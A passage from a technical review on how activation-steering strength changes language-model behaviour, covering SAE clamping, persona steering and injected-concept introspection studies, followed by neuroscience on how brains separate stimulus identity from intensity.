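An alternative to ordinary steering is to clamp an SAE latent, or fix its activation at a chosen value. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They split each activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed the value of one latent, left the error unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. Changing a latent from z to c adds (c − z)d to the vector, where d is the latent's decoder direction. Clamping to 10 adds 10d where the latent is inactive but only 4d where its value is already 6, while ordinary steering with α = 10 adds 10d in both cases.

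The unit of strength also varies between experiments.

| Scale of the direction | Effect of a strength of 1 |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | Moves the average activation without the trait to the average with it |
| Vector of length one | Moves the activation by a distance of 1 |
| Multiple of the observed maximum | Sets the latent to its highest value on the SAE's training data |

Suppose the two mean activations are 12 apart and the latent's highest value is 30. A strength of 4 then moves the activation by 48 with a difference-of-means vector, by 4 with a vector of length one, and by as much as 120 with clamping. Strengths from different experiments therefore have to be converted before they can be compared.

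Steering can have four outcomes. It may have no measurable effect. It may have a graded effect, such as replies that become steadily more flattering. It may produce behaviour that differs in kind from what happened at lower strengths. Or it may make the model's text incoherent.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In the best-known example of an apparent change in kind, Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its observed maximum, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, was milder in most conversations. For example, when asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

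In the demonstration, the model both mentioned the bridge and claimed to be the bridge, depending on the question. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it answered that it looked like the bridge. Answering that question requires a self-description, so a general tendency to bring up the bridge could produce a claim about identity without any change in strength. These examples do not come from a sweep over strengths, so they do not establish that the model mentions the bridge at moderate strength and claims to be the bridge at high strength.

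Other latents kept their meaning well outside their natural range. Clamping a latent for errors in code to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. At −5 times its maximum, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Clamping a latent for addition to five times its maximum made the model treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and answer 3.

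Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp a latent outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because natural text activates several related latents together, while clamping changes only one. For example, suppose a passage about the bridge activates the bridge latent and four related latents at 1 each, and each related direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the bridge direction. The projection on the bridge direction is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so matching it with the bridge latent alone requires a clamp of 3. A clamp above the observed maximum can therefore produce a natural projection, although the rest of the vector will still differ. A clamp of 10 would be too high even in this example. When they clamped latents to about ±100 times their maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

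*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the latent's name and the tenfold intervention both come from the extreme end of the latent's range. The experiment shows what the direction does when it overwhelms the model, but gives little evidence about what the latent does at its median activation.

### The usable range

A few months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 latents related to social bias and politics, with factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was highest between −5 and 5 for all 29 latents and dropped sharply outside that range. If these factors are multiples of the observed maximum, as in the earlier paper, the tenfold clamp on the bridge latent was outside the −5 to 5 range.

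Steering had side effects even within that range. Raising the steering strength of a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. Steering a latent for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a latent about immigration. Anthropic concludes that the texts that activate a latent do not reliably predict the effects of steering it.

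These side effects would be evidence of magnitude coding only if the mixture of effects changed as steering strength grew, for example if gender bias rose up to a factor of 2 and age bias rose only above that. If a direction affects both gender bias and age bias at every strength, its meaning is broader than its name but does not depend on steering strength.

The usable range also depends on the trait. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards personality traits and used a language model to score trait expression and coherence separately, each from 0 to 100. The table shows the highest trait score reached by adding a difference-of-means vector while average coherence stayed at 75 or above.

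| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Sycophantic | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Hallucinating | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |

Jin and colleagues also trained a small network that moves each activation along a path that depends on the activation and on a description of the trait. This raised the scores for evil to 43.0, 71.5 and 68.9, which suggests that these models can be coherent and evil at the same time. The low scores from simple addition therefore come at least partly from moving every activation along the same straight line.

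*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar contrast for honesty and compassion in Qwen3.6 27B. It compares uniform steering with two methods that shift activations in a more controlled way. Only uniform steering became less coherent as the coefficient grew.

### Graded effects

Within the usable range, the effect of steering usually changes gradually with strength. Persona vectors, for example, are directions for character traits that researchers extract automatically from a description of the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expression of the trait rises monotonically with the size of the steering coefficient.

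Jin and colleagues used this regularity to calibrate their controller. They measured trait scores at several strengths and fitted a curve to choose the strength for each requested score. For sycophancy in Qwen3 8B, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 gave average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions, with coherence around 90. These results are good evidence that intermediate levels of a trait exist, but weaker evidence about distance along one direction, because the controller doesn't follow a single direction and the fitted curve is not allowed to fall.

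The average score can also rise smoothly when each prompt's reply switches abruptly from neutral to sycophantic, if the switches happen at different strengths. Braun shows that the effects of steering vary a lot between inputs. In his tests of steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, steering was more reliable when the differences between matched pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction.

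Braun concludes that a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the less steerable behaviours. This could be because a behaviour's meaning changes with distance along a direction, because the behaviour lies on a curve, or because its direction differs in each context. Examples that differ in many irrelevant ways would also produce low agreement. Unreliable steering is therefore a reason to look for a nonlinear code, but it does not show which kind.

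### Reporting an injected concept

Experiments on introspection provide the clearest case in which only intermediate strengths work. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injected vector was the activation for a word such as "dust" minus the average activation for other words. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before naming the word, and identified the concept correctly.

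At the best layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. It reported no injected thought in any of 100 trials without an injection. All four outcomes appear in this experiment:

- At low strengths, the model usually answered that it detected nothing.
- As strength grew, replies to unrelated questions mentioned the injected concept more and more often.
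- At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes reported that something had been injected, which is a change in kind from merely mentioning the concept.
- At high strengths, the concept took over the reply, and eventually the text became garbled.

The direction seems to represent the same concept at every steering strength, since the model does not mention the concept less often as strength grows. The success rate does rise and then fall, as it would if only a middle range of magnitudes encoded the concept. But success requires coherence as well as detection, and coherence falls at high strength.

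*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that the middle range of steering strengths differs between models. Qwen3 235B reported injections at lower strengths than Llama 3.1 405B. The analysis kept only strengths from 7 to 10 for Llama. Coherence declined in both models as strength grew.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detection of injections was only a bias towards "yes". At a strength of 5 in the first layer, the model seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by about as much for factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater (3.22), as for the question about injected thoughts (3.19). Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no such bias, so the objection does not apply to his main result.

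The smaller model could still compare strengths. When Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into one sentence at strength 3 and another at strength 7, it picked the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Later computation can therefore use the strength of an injection separately from its content.

### Competition between possible replies

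A change in kind can occur even if the steering direction has exactly the same effect at every strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for next-token probabilities in a simplified language model. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after texts with a concept minus its average after texts without it. Steering with the difference of means then gives

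p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) exp(αM(z))

where p₀ is the probability without steering. The probability of a token rises as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises this average, so most tokens eventually fall below it and become less likely again. Only the tokens with the largest M keep rising.

The same competition could turn mentions of the bridge into claims to be the bridge. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model gives one of three kinds of reply, with initial probabilities of about 99%, 1% and 0.001% and M values of 0, 1 and 2.

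| α | Ordinary reply | Mentions the bridge | Claims to be the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 63% | 35% | 2% |
| 6 | 15% | 61% | 24% |
| 8 | 1% | 25% | 74% |

An observer would see two qualitative changes, although the direction stays the same. Each unit of steering strength α adds 1 to the log-odds that the model claims to be the bridge rather than only mentioning it.

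Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted pattern in eleven language models. Most of the tokens they tracked became more likely and then less likely as α grew, while a few kept rising. A judge's ratings of whether the target concept was present mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

Even at α = 200, many of the most likely tokens were still related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "geometric" for mathematics. This is evidence against the direction having a second, unrelated meaning at extreme strength. But at that strength the steering vector affects the output mostly through its direct path along the residual stream, so the result is little evidence of how the layers between the steering point and the output respond to moderate strengths.

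### Thresholds in later layers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's ability to report that a vector was injected to two groups of latents in the layers after the injection. Competition at the output does not explain such reports, because the vector for "dust" has no obvious connection to the idea of being injected.

Latents in the later group, called gates, promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and their activity falls as the experimenter steers more strongly in either direction. Latents in the earlier group, called evidence carriers, suppress the gates. Each evidence carrier responds to its own set of directions and becomes more active as steering strength grows. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer "Yes".

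Experiments that changed the gates directly support this account. Resetting the top gates to the values they have without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed values into a run without an injection raised the rate to as much as 25.1%. Removing the evidence carriers at strength 4 roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

This kind of gate is an interval readout around the ordinary activation, built like the earlier ReLU example. It is therefore the best evidence that thresholds in a large language model can cause a steady change in steering strength to produce a qualitatively different effect.

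Many unrelated concepts suppress the same gates, however, so the gates respond to how unusual an activation is, not to which concept it contains. They therefore don't give the direction for "dust" a second meaning. Opposite directions can also both trigger detection. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detects, the experiment steered along the difference between their vectors and then along its negative, and both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. One readout thus uses a direction to identify a concept, while another uses it to measure how abnormal the activation is.

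### Plateaus and saturation

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured activation plateaus, where small rotations of an activation barely affect the output. These plateaus may explain why weak steering can do nothing. If later layers correct small disturbances, steering has little effect until it is strong enough to push the activation off the plateau, and then the effect appears suddenly. Hahami and colleagues also propose that later layers damp an injection, and that a model can report on it only if enough computation follows before the damping removes the signal. This fits their finding that strength comparisons worked for injections in early layers but fell to chance from layer 15 onwards.

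A flat start to a curve is weak evidence of a plateau. In the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has no plateau, the increase in prediction loss is proportional to the square of the steering strength α near zero, so a tenth of the strength causes a hundredth of the increase. Sampling can also make the start of a curve look flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 384 replies at each strength, so a behaviour whose probability had risen a hundredfold to 0.1% would usually not appear. Measuring log-odds would distinguish a real plateau from these cases, because only a real plateau would keep the log-odds flat too.

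One plateau around the ordinary activation also can't explain why one effect replaces another, which would take several plateaus along the same direction.

At large steering strengths, normalization causes the effect to saturate, because the steering vector makes up nearly all of the normalized activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach values that depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. In their experiments, the prediction loss levelled off at large strengths, as this result implies.

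Saturation explains why strongly steered models drift off topic. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steered models often abandoned the user's request in favour of the steered behaviour, and that coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. But saturation makes the effects of high strengths more alike, so behaviour should settle down rather than keep taking on new meanings. It can contribute to a change in kind by shrinking other features. If the features that describe the model as an assistant become too weak to affect the output, the model is more likely to claim to be a bridge.

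### Activations outside the natural range

Anthropic acknowledges that steering may put a model into states that are "ungrammatical" for it. Commenters raised the same objection to Black and colleagues' scaled activations.

Lindsey found a similar effect when injecting "vegetables" at high strength, which produced the reply "fruits and vegetables are good for me". He describes this as a loss of identity and classifies it, along with other failures at high strength, as "brain damage". If very strong steering can disrupt a model's self-description even for an unrelated concept, the claim to be a bridge is probably a general effect of oversteering and not a second meaning of the bridge direction.

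Strengths beyond the natural range are also unlikely to have meanings of their own, because training can assign a meaning to a level only if some inputs produce it. No text in the SAE's training data activated the bridge latent at ten times its maximum, so the model had little or no opportunity to learn a meaning for that level. A real second meaning therefore has to lie within the natural range.

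### What a fair test requires

A fair test of magnitude-dependent meaning should keep the steered projection within the range that ordinary inputs produce. The projection has to be checked for each input, because the same coefficient can push some inputs outside that range but not others.

A steering study should also compare the direction with random directions of equal norm. If the random directions change behaviour in the same way, the change comes from the size of the disturbance, not its direction. This control is fairly easy to pass, because models seem to respond less to random directions. In Lindsey's experiment, the model detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. Directions for unrelated concepts, scaled to the same norm, would be a stricter control.

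Finally, the test should score content separately from fluency, because a combined score can peak at a middle strength even when the content score keeps rising. Suppose that as strength grows, the share of replies about a concept rises from 20% to 60% to 90%, while the share of fluent replies falls from 95% to 80% to 10%. If the two are independent at each strength, the share of replies that are both is 19%, then 48%, then 9%.

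Lindsey's experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. It includes random vectors of matched norm, and its judge assessed coherence and identification separately, although the headline success rate combines them. Its weakness is the range of strengths. A concept vector at strength 1 already reproduces the average difference between a prompt about that word and prompts about other words, so the most successful strengths are two to four times a typical natural difference. Lindsey also used the random vectors to test whether the model noticed an injection, not whether a concept's meaning changed with distance.

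The other experiments are further from a fair test. Templeton and colleagues mostly used values above the natural maximum. Jin and colleagues scored content and coherence separately, but chose strengths by their effect on the output and compared their method only with other ways of steering towards the same trait. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the concept and the prediction loss separately, but used steering strengths up to 200 times the difference between the two averages. These sweeps are useful for learning how to control a model and where it breaks down, but they mostly did not test the strengths that matter most for magnitude coding.

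## How sensory systems separate identity from intensity

Brains face the same ambiguity as a readout of a single projection. A photoreceptor can respond equally to dim light at its preferred wavelength and to bright light at another, so its response alone determines neither colour nor brightness. Animals usually need to know both identity and intensity. A mouse following a scent trail has to recognize the smell at any concentration and notice small changes in concentration to find the source. *Mushroom body output neurons MBON-a1/a2 define an odor intensity channel* (2023) puts the range of light intensities at about ten billion to one and cites evidence that rats recognize odours over a 50,000-fold range of concentrations.

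The firing rates of a group of neurons form an activation vector with one entry per neuron. In the simplest scheme, the identity of a stimulus would set the direction of this vector and its intensity would set the length. But neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the length can't keep growing in proportion to intensity. If each neuron levels off separately, the direction changes too.

### Divisive normalization

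In 1992 David Heeger proposed divisive normalization to explain how neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to patterns of different contrast. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* (2025) gives a common form of the equation:

R_j = γ D_j^n / (σ^n + D_1^n + D_2^n + …)

D_j is the drive to neuron j, usually a weighted sum of its inputs, and R_j is its response. The sum in the denominator runs over a pool of neurons that includes neuron j. The constant γ sets the maximum response, n is an exponent, and σ sets the level of drive at which responses begin to saturate.

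Suppose two neurons respond to the same striped pattern. The drive to neuron 1 equals the contrast in per cent, and the drive to neuron 2 is half of that. Let γ be 100 spikes per second, σ be 10 and n be 2. The last column shows the ratio of the two responses if each neuron divides only by σ² plus its own squared drive.

| Contrast | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Ratio | Ratio without a shared pool |
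|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.0 | 4.8 | 23.8 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 66.7 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 79.0 | 19.8 | 98.8 | 4 | 1.05 |

When the two neurons share a pool, their responses have the same denominator, so the ratio between them stays at 4 and the activation vector keeps its direction. Without a shared pool, both neurons approach their maximum at high contrast, and it is no longer possible to tell from their responses which one the pattern suits better.

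The total still carries some information about contrast, but mostly at low contrast. Raising the contrast from 5% to 20% more than triples the total, while raising it from 20% to 80% increases it by only 19%.

Recordings from V1 fit this account well. A V1 neuron responds best to stripes of one orientation, and its tuning curve, which plots its response to each orientation, keeps the same shape as contrast rises. Its responses to a less suitable orientation level off at about the same contrast as its responses to the preferred one, even though the firing rate is much lower. A limit that depends on the contrast of the whole pattern can explain this, but a limit on the neuron's firing rate cannot. Adding a second set of stripes at right angles also weakens the response to the preferred stripes, even though the second set alone causes no response.

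This suppression makes a weak pattern hard to detect next to a strong one. In the example, a neuron with a drive of 5 fires at 20 spikes per second if nothing else is active, but at about 1 if another neuron in the pool has a drive of 50. For a later neuron, this rate is therefore an inaccurate measure of the first pattern's strength, just as a component's size in the normalized residual stream is an inaccurate measure of its original size for a transformer layer.

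The pool in real brains is less uniform than in the example. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021) fitted a normalization model to the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images and found that the weights in the pool depend on orientation. If neurons have different pools, contrast invariance is only approximate. For instance, if each neuron in the example gives its own squared drive a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of 0.5, the ratio of their responses falls from 3.7 at 5% contrast to 2.7 at 80%.

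RMSNorm is close to a special case of Heeger's equation. Before the learned gains, the square of its i-th output is

d·x_i² / (dε + x_1² + … + x_d²)

which is divisive normalization with n = 2, γ = d and σ² = dε. Squaring removes the sign, but *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* gives each V1 neuron a partner with the opposite preference, so that one responds to positive drive and the other to negative drive. It also puts n at about 2 for V1.

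Normalization in V1 and in a transformer differs mainly in the size of the constant. In V1, σ lies within the range of contrasts that an animal normally sees, so the total response still varies with contrast. In a transformer, ε is so small that normalization removes almost all information about the vector's overall length. RMSNorm also weights every coordinate equally in the pool, so apart from the gains, it preserves direction more exactly than V1 does.

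### Lateral inhibition in the fly

In fruit flies, each olfactory receptor neuron usually carries one selective type of receptor. Neurons with the same receptor type connect to the same small region of the antennal lobe, called a glomerulus, where they excite projection neurons that carry the signal further into the brain. In *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010) controlled a projection neuron's own input separately from the input to other glomeruli. They did this by mixing a "private" odour, which activates only one receptor type, with a "public" odour, which activates many types but not that one.

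With the private odour alone, the response rose along a saturating curve. Adding the public odour weakened the response, and drugs that block the inhibitory transmitter GABA removed this effect. An additional term in the denominator described the results best:

PN = R_max · ORN^1.5 / (ORN^1.5 + σ^1.5 + s^1.5)

PN is the projection neuron's firing rate, R_max is its maximum, and ORN is the firing rate of the receptor neurons that drive it. The suppression s grows in proportion to the total activity of all receptor neurons. The equation also predicted responses to odours that Olsen and colleagues had not used to fit it, explaining 95% of the variance in one glomerulus and 87% in another.

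To estimate the effect on the whole population, Olsen and colleagues applied the equation to published responses of 24 receptor types to 176 stimuli. Among the receptor neurons, the first principal component, which mostly follows intensity, accounted for 49% of the variance. This share was 52% with saturation but no inhibition, and 25% with inhibition. They then trained simple threshold units, each to recognize one of 19 odours at three concentrations. The units did best with this form of inhibition because it made the responses to different concentrations more alike.

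These population results are simulations based on detailed measurements from two glomeruli. Flies can still tell concentrations apart, and Olsen and colleagues suggest that this is because normalization is incomplete. In their simulation, the strongest stimuli still produced substantially larger population responses than the weakest.

It is less clear which neurons provide the inhibition. Strube-Bloss, Grabe and colleagues (2017), in *Calcium imaging revealed no modulatory effect on odor-evoked responses*, silenced two groups of inhibitory neurons in the antennal lobe and found no change in the lobe's responses to odours. Since blocking GABA did have an effect, other inhibitory neurons may be responsible, or different groups may compensate for each other.

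Receptor neurons also adapt to background smells, which could distort the pattern across receptor types. More recent work by Brandão, Ramirez and colleagues indicates that inhibitory feedback at the receptor neurons' axon terminals compensates for this adaptation. Calcium responses at the terminals don't depend on the background when odor concentration rises, but they do when it falls.

### Concentration as a change of pattern in the locust

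*Neural Circuit Dynamics and Ensemble Coding in the Locust and Fruit Fly* (Jayaraman, 2007) includes a 2003 study that Jayaraman did with Mark Stopfer and Gilles Laurent, in which odor concentration changed the pattern of neural activity but not the total. The researchers recorded from 110 projection neurons while locusts smelled three odorants at five concentrations, 15 times each. The average firing rate was the same for every odorant and concentration, so total activity could not represent intensity.

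Individual neurons were no more useful for separating identity from concentration, because a change in concentration could alter a neuron's firing pattern as much as a change of odorant did, sometimes abruptly. One neuron, for example, responded to a weak cherry odour with a burst of spikes followed by a pause, and to a stronger one with a pause followed by a burst. But across all the neurons, the patterns for different concentrations of one odorant formed a cluster, within which they changed fairly gradually.

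In these recordings, identity therefore corresponds to a region of activity space, and concentration to a position within that region. This differs from the simple scheme in which a vector's direction represents identity and its length represents intensity. The vectors here record firing over time, with a separate entry for each moment, so a change in when a neuron fires changes the vector's direction even if the number of spikes stays the same.

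Higher concentrations also strengthened the shared rhythm in which projection neurons fire. Jayaraman and his co-workers attribute this mainly to tighter synchrony. The average phase at which neurons fired within each cycle did not change, which counts against John Hopfield's proposal that phase encodes intensity, at least in this part of the locust brain.

### Which neurons fire, and when, in the mouse

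In mammals, the olfactory bulb does a similar job to the antennal lobe and sends its output to the piriform cortex. Bolding and Franks (2017), in *Complementary codes for odor identity and intensity in olfactory cortex*, recorded from 459 piriform neurons in awake mice. They presented two of their odorants at four concentrations, from 0.03% to 1%. Neither the number of activated neurons nor their firing rates rose with concentration, but the timing of responses changed. At every concentration, a first wave of responses arrived soon after the mouse inhaled. The peak of a second wave came earlier as concentration rose, moving from 206 to 136 milliseconds.

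They then trained a linear classifier on three descriptions of the same activity. The table shows how many neurons the classifier needed to reach 90% accuracy.

| Description of the activity | Odorant at a new concentration | Concentration of a known odorant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each neuron fired more than usual | 310 | Not reached |
| Number of spikes | 370 | 425 |
| Number of spikes in each 30 milliseconds | 425 | 210 |

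Knowing only whether each neuron responded was enough to identify an odor, and the differences for identity were not statistically significant. For concentration, using response timing halved the number of neurons needed. Identity could also be decoded sooner, within about 100 milliseconds of inhalation, while accuracy for concentration rose over the next 100 milliseconds.

The separation is incomplete, because the set of active neurons also depends on concentration. The classifier could predict concentration much better than chance from the yes-or-no description alone. Spike counts differed as much between responses to one odorant at concentrations 30 times apart as between responses to two different odorants. *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex* (2017) also found that piriform patterns change substantially with concentration in anaesthetized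 mice. But many of the odour-selective neurons in that study responded nearly the same at all concentrations, and these neurons were enough to identify the odour. A readout that weights only the stable neurons can therefore be invariant to concentration even when the whole activation vector is not.

Bolding and Franks (2018), in *Recurrent cortical circuits implement concentration-invariant odor coding*, tested how the cortex produces this stability by recording from the bulb and the cortex at the same time. Changing the concentration altered the bulb's population response as much as changing the odorant did, but it altered the cortex's response significantly less. More than half of the cortical responses came within 60 milliseconds of inhalation. Inhibition then suppressed the cortex for the rest of the sniff, even though the bulb continued to send input.

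This inhibition comes from within the cortex. The first cortical neurons to respond excite inhibitory neurons, which then suppress the others, with stronger suppression at higher concentrations. When Bolding and Franks used a toxin to block the output of the excitatory neurons, responses became larger and longer and rose steeply with concentration, and a classifier could no longer identify odours across concentrations. This is the best causal evidence here that a particular circuit makes a representation of identity independent of intensity. In the 2017 paper's recordings, the bulb's total activity did not change significantly with concentration, but in the 2018 paper's it rose, so it is uncertain how much normalization happens before the cortex.

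### The earliest responses

Cutting off late input helps only if the early input identifies the odour. In *A primacy code for odor identity*, Wilson, Serrano and colleagues (2017) propose that it does. As a mouse inhales, the concentration in its nose rises from zero, so the receptors most sensitive to the odorant always respond first. A higher concentration also activates less sensitive receptors, but later in the sniff. The brain could therefore identify an odour from the first few active glomeruli and ignore the rest.

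In one experiment, mice whose olfactory receptor neurons also respond to light learned to distinguish two odours at concentrations that varied 100-fold. A flash of light scrambled the signals from the nose at a chosen time after inhalation. A flash within about 50 milliseconds reduced accuracy from 92% to as little as 56%, close to chance, but a flash after about 100 milliseconds had almost no effect. At a tenth of the concentration, the mice needed about 13 milliseconds longer to distinguish the odours, as expected if sensitive receptors take longer to reach their threshold in weaker odour.

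Recordings from the olfactory bulb gave partial support. Of 119 units excited by the odorant pinene, only 15 responded at all three concentrations tested. At the highest concentration, these stable units responded after 86 milliseconds on average, compared with 149 for the others. But some stable units responded late, and the order in which units responded changed with concentration. The change in order is a problem for models such as the one in *A transformation from temporal to ensemble coding in a model of piriform cortex* (Stern, Bolding and colleagues, 2018), which represents a higher concentration by making every glomerulus respond sooner in the same order.

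The primacy account also conflicts with some forms of divisive normalization. *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* (2024) points out that a neuron must wait for the late glomeruli to respond before it can divide by the activity of all glomeruli, which seems too slow for a decision based on the first 100 milliseconds. Dividing by a running total would avoid the delay, but early in a sniff that total would include only the early glomeruli, so the two accounts would make similar predictions.

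*Rapid Bayesian learning in the mammalian olfactory system* (2020) models how the olfactory system learns, and treats the concentration-invariant signal as the probability that an odour is present. The model estimates concentration separately, because concentration is useful for finding the source but is a poor guide to how much food to expect there. In the terms used earlier for activation strength, the probability is evidence and the concentration is degree. A faint smell that a mouse recognizes with certainty would be high in evidence and low in degree.

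### When intensity changes quality

Perceived identity can change with intensity. Indole smells of flowers when dilute and of faeces when concentrated. Colour also shifts with brightness. In the Bezold–Brücke effect, many reddish and greenish lights look yellower as they get brighter, and violet lights look bluer.

For smells, the recruitment of less sensitive receptors offers an explanation. Suppose an odorant activates two receptor types, which reach half their maximum response at concentrations of 1 and 100. If each response is c/(c + K), where c is the concentration and K is the half-maximum point, the pair of responses changes as follows:

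| Concentration | Sensitive receptor | Less sensitive receptor | Angle from the sensitive receptor's axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1° |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 27° |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 45° |

The activation vector gets longer and also changes direction. Dividing both responses by a shared total changes only the length, so normalization can preserve identity only if the pattern of drive is already roughly constant, as it is for stripes at different contrasts. Colour vision has no further receptor types to recruit in bright light, but the ratio between the existing types' responses can still change if each saturates separately, as in the last column of the contrast table.

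*Perceptual constancy for an odor is acquired through changes in primary sensory neurons* (2024) measured how glomeruli respond to an odour that is perceived differently at low and high concentrations. For the weak percept, the glomerulus that best predicted the percept was also the first to respond, as the primacy account predicts. For the strong percept, the same glomerulus responded later than some others, and its signal soon faded. Its adaptation, on a scale where 1 is complete adaptation, rose from 0.34 at the highest concentration of the weak percept to about 1 for the strong one. So the most sensitive receptors can lose influence at high concentration instead of determining the odour's identity.

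Such shifts do not require magnitude coding, even though more of the same substance has a different meaning. If the activation vector turns as concentration rises, one ordinary linear readout can respond to the direction for "flowers" and another to the direction for "faeces". The meaning then changes with the concentration of the stimulus, not with distance along one direction in the brain.

### Neurons that prefer a middle concentration

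Insects provide a closer parallel to magnitude coding. Projection neurons pass their signals to Kenyon cells, which help insects learn about odours. According to *A model for non-monotonic intensity coding* (2015), the responses of receptor and projection neurons in flies mostly rise with concentration, but some Kenyon cells respond most at a middle concentration and less above it. Animals readily learn to associate a particular intensity of an odour with a reward or punishment.

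In a model by Luo and colleagues, projection neurons excite Kenyon cells directly and also inhibit them through a shared inhibitory neuron. This circuit could make a Kenyon cell's response peak at an intermediate level of input. If the inhibition starts at a higher input than the excitation but then rises faster, the cell responds only within a limited range of inputs, which makes it an interval readout. For example, with input a, the response relu(a − 2 relu(a − 1)) rises to 1 at a = 1 and returns to zero at a = 2.

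If a fly learned to expect sugar only at a middle concentration of an odour, that concentration would have a meaning the fly could not infer from higher and lower ones, which both predict no sugar. However, concentration usually changes the direction of the population response too, so Kenyon cells could respond selectively to the middle concentration without decoding distance along a single direction. The private odours of Olsen and colleagues would allow a cleaner test, because each activates only one receptor type, and raising its concentration therefore moves the receptor neurons' activity along a single axis. If flies could still learn to respond to a middle concentration and not to a higher one, a later stage of the circuit would have to map different distances along that axis to different meanings.
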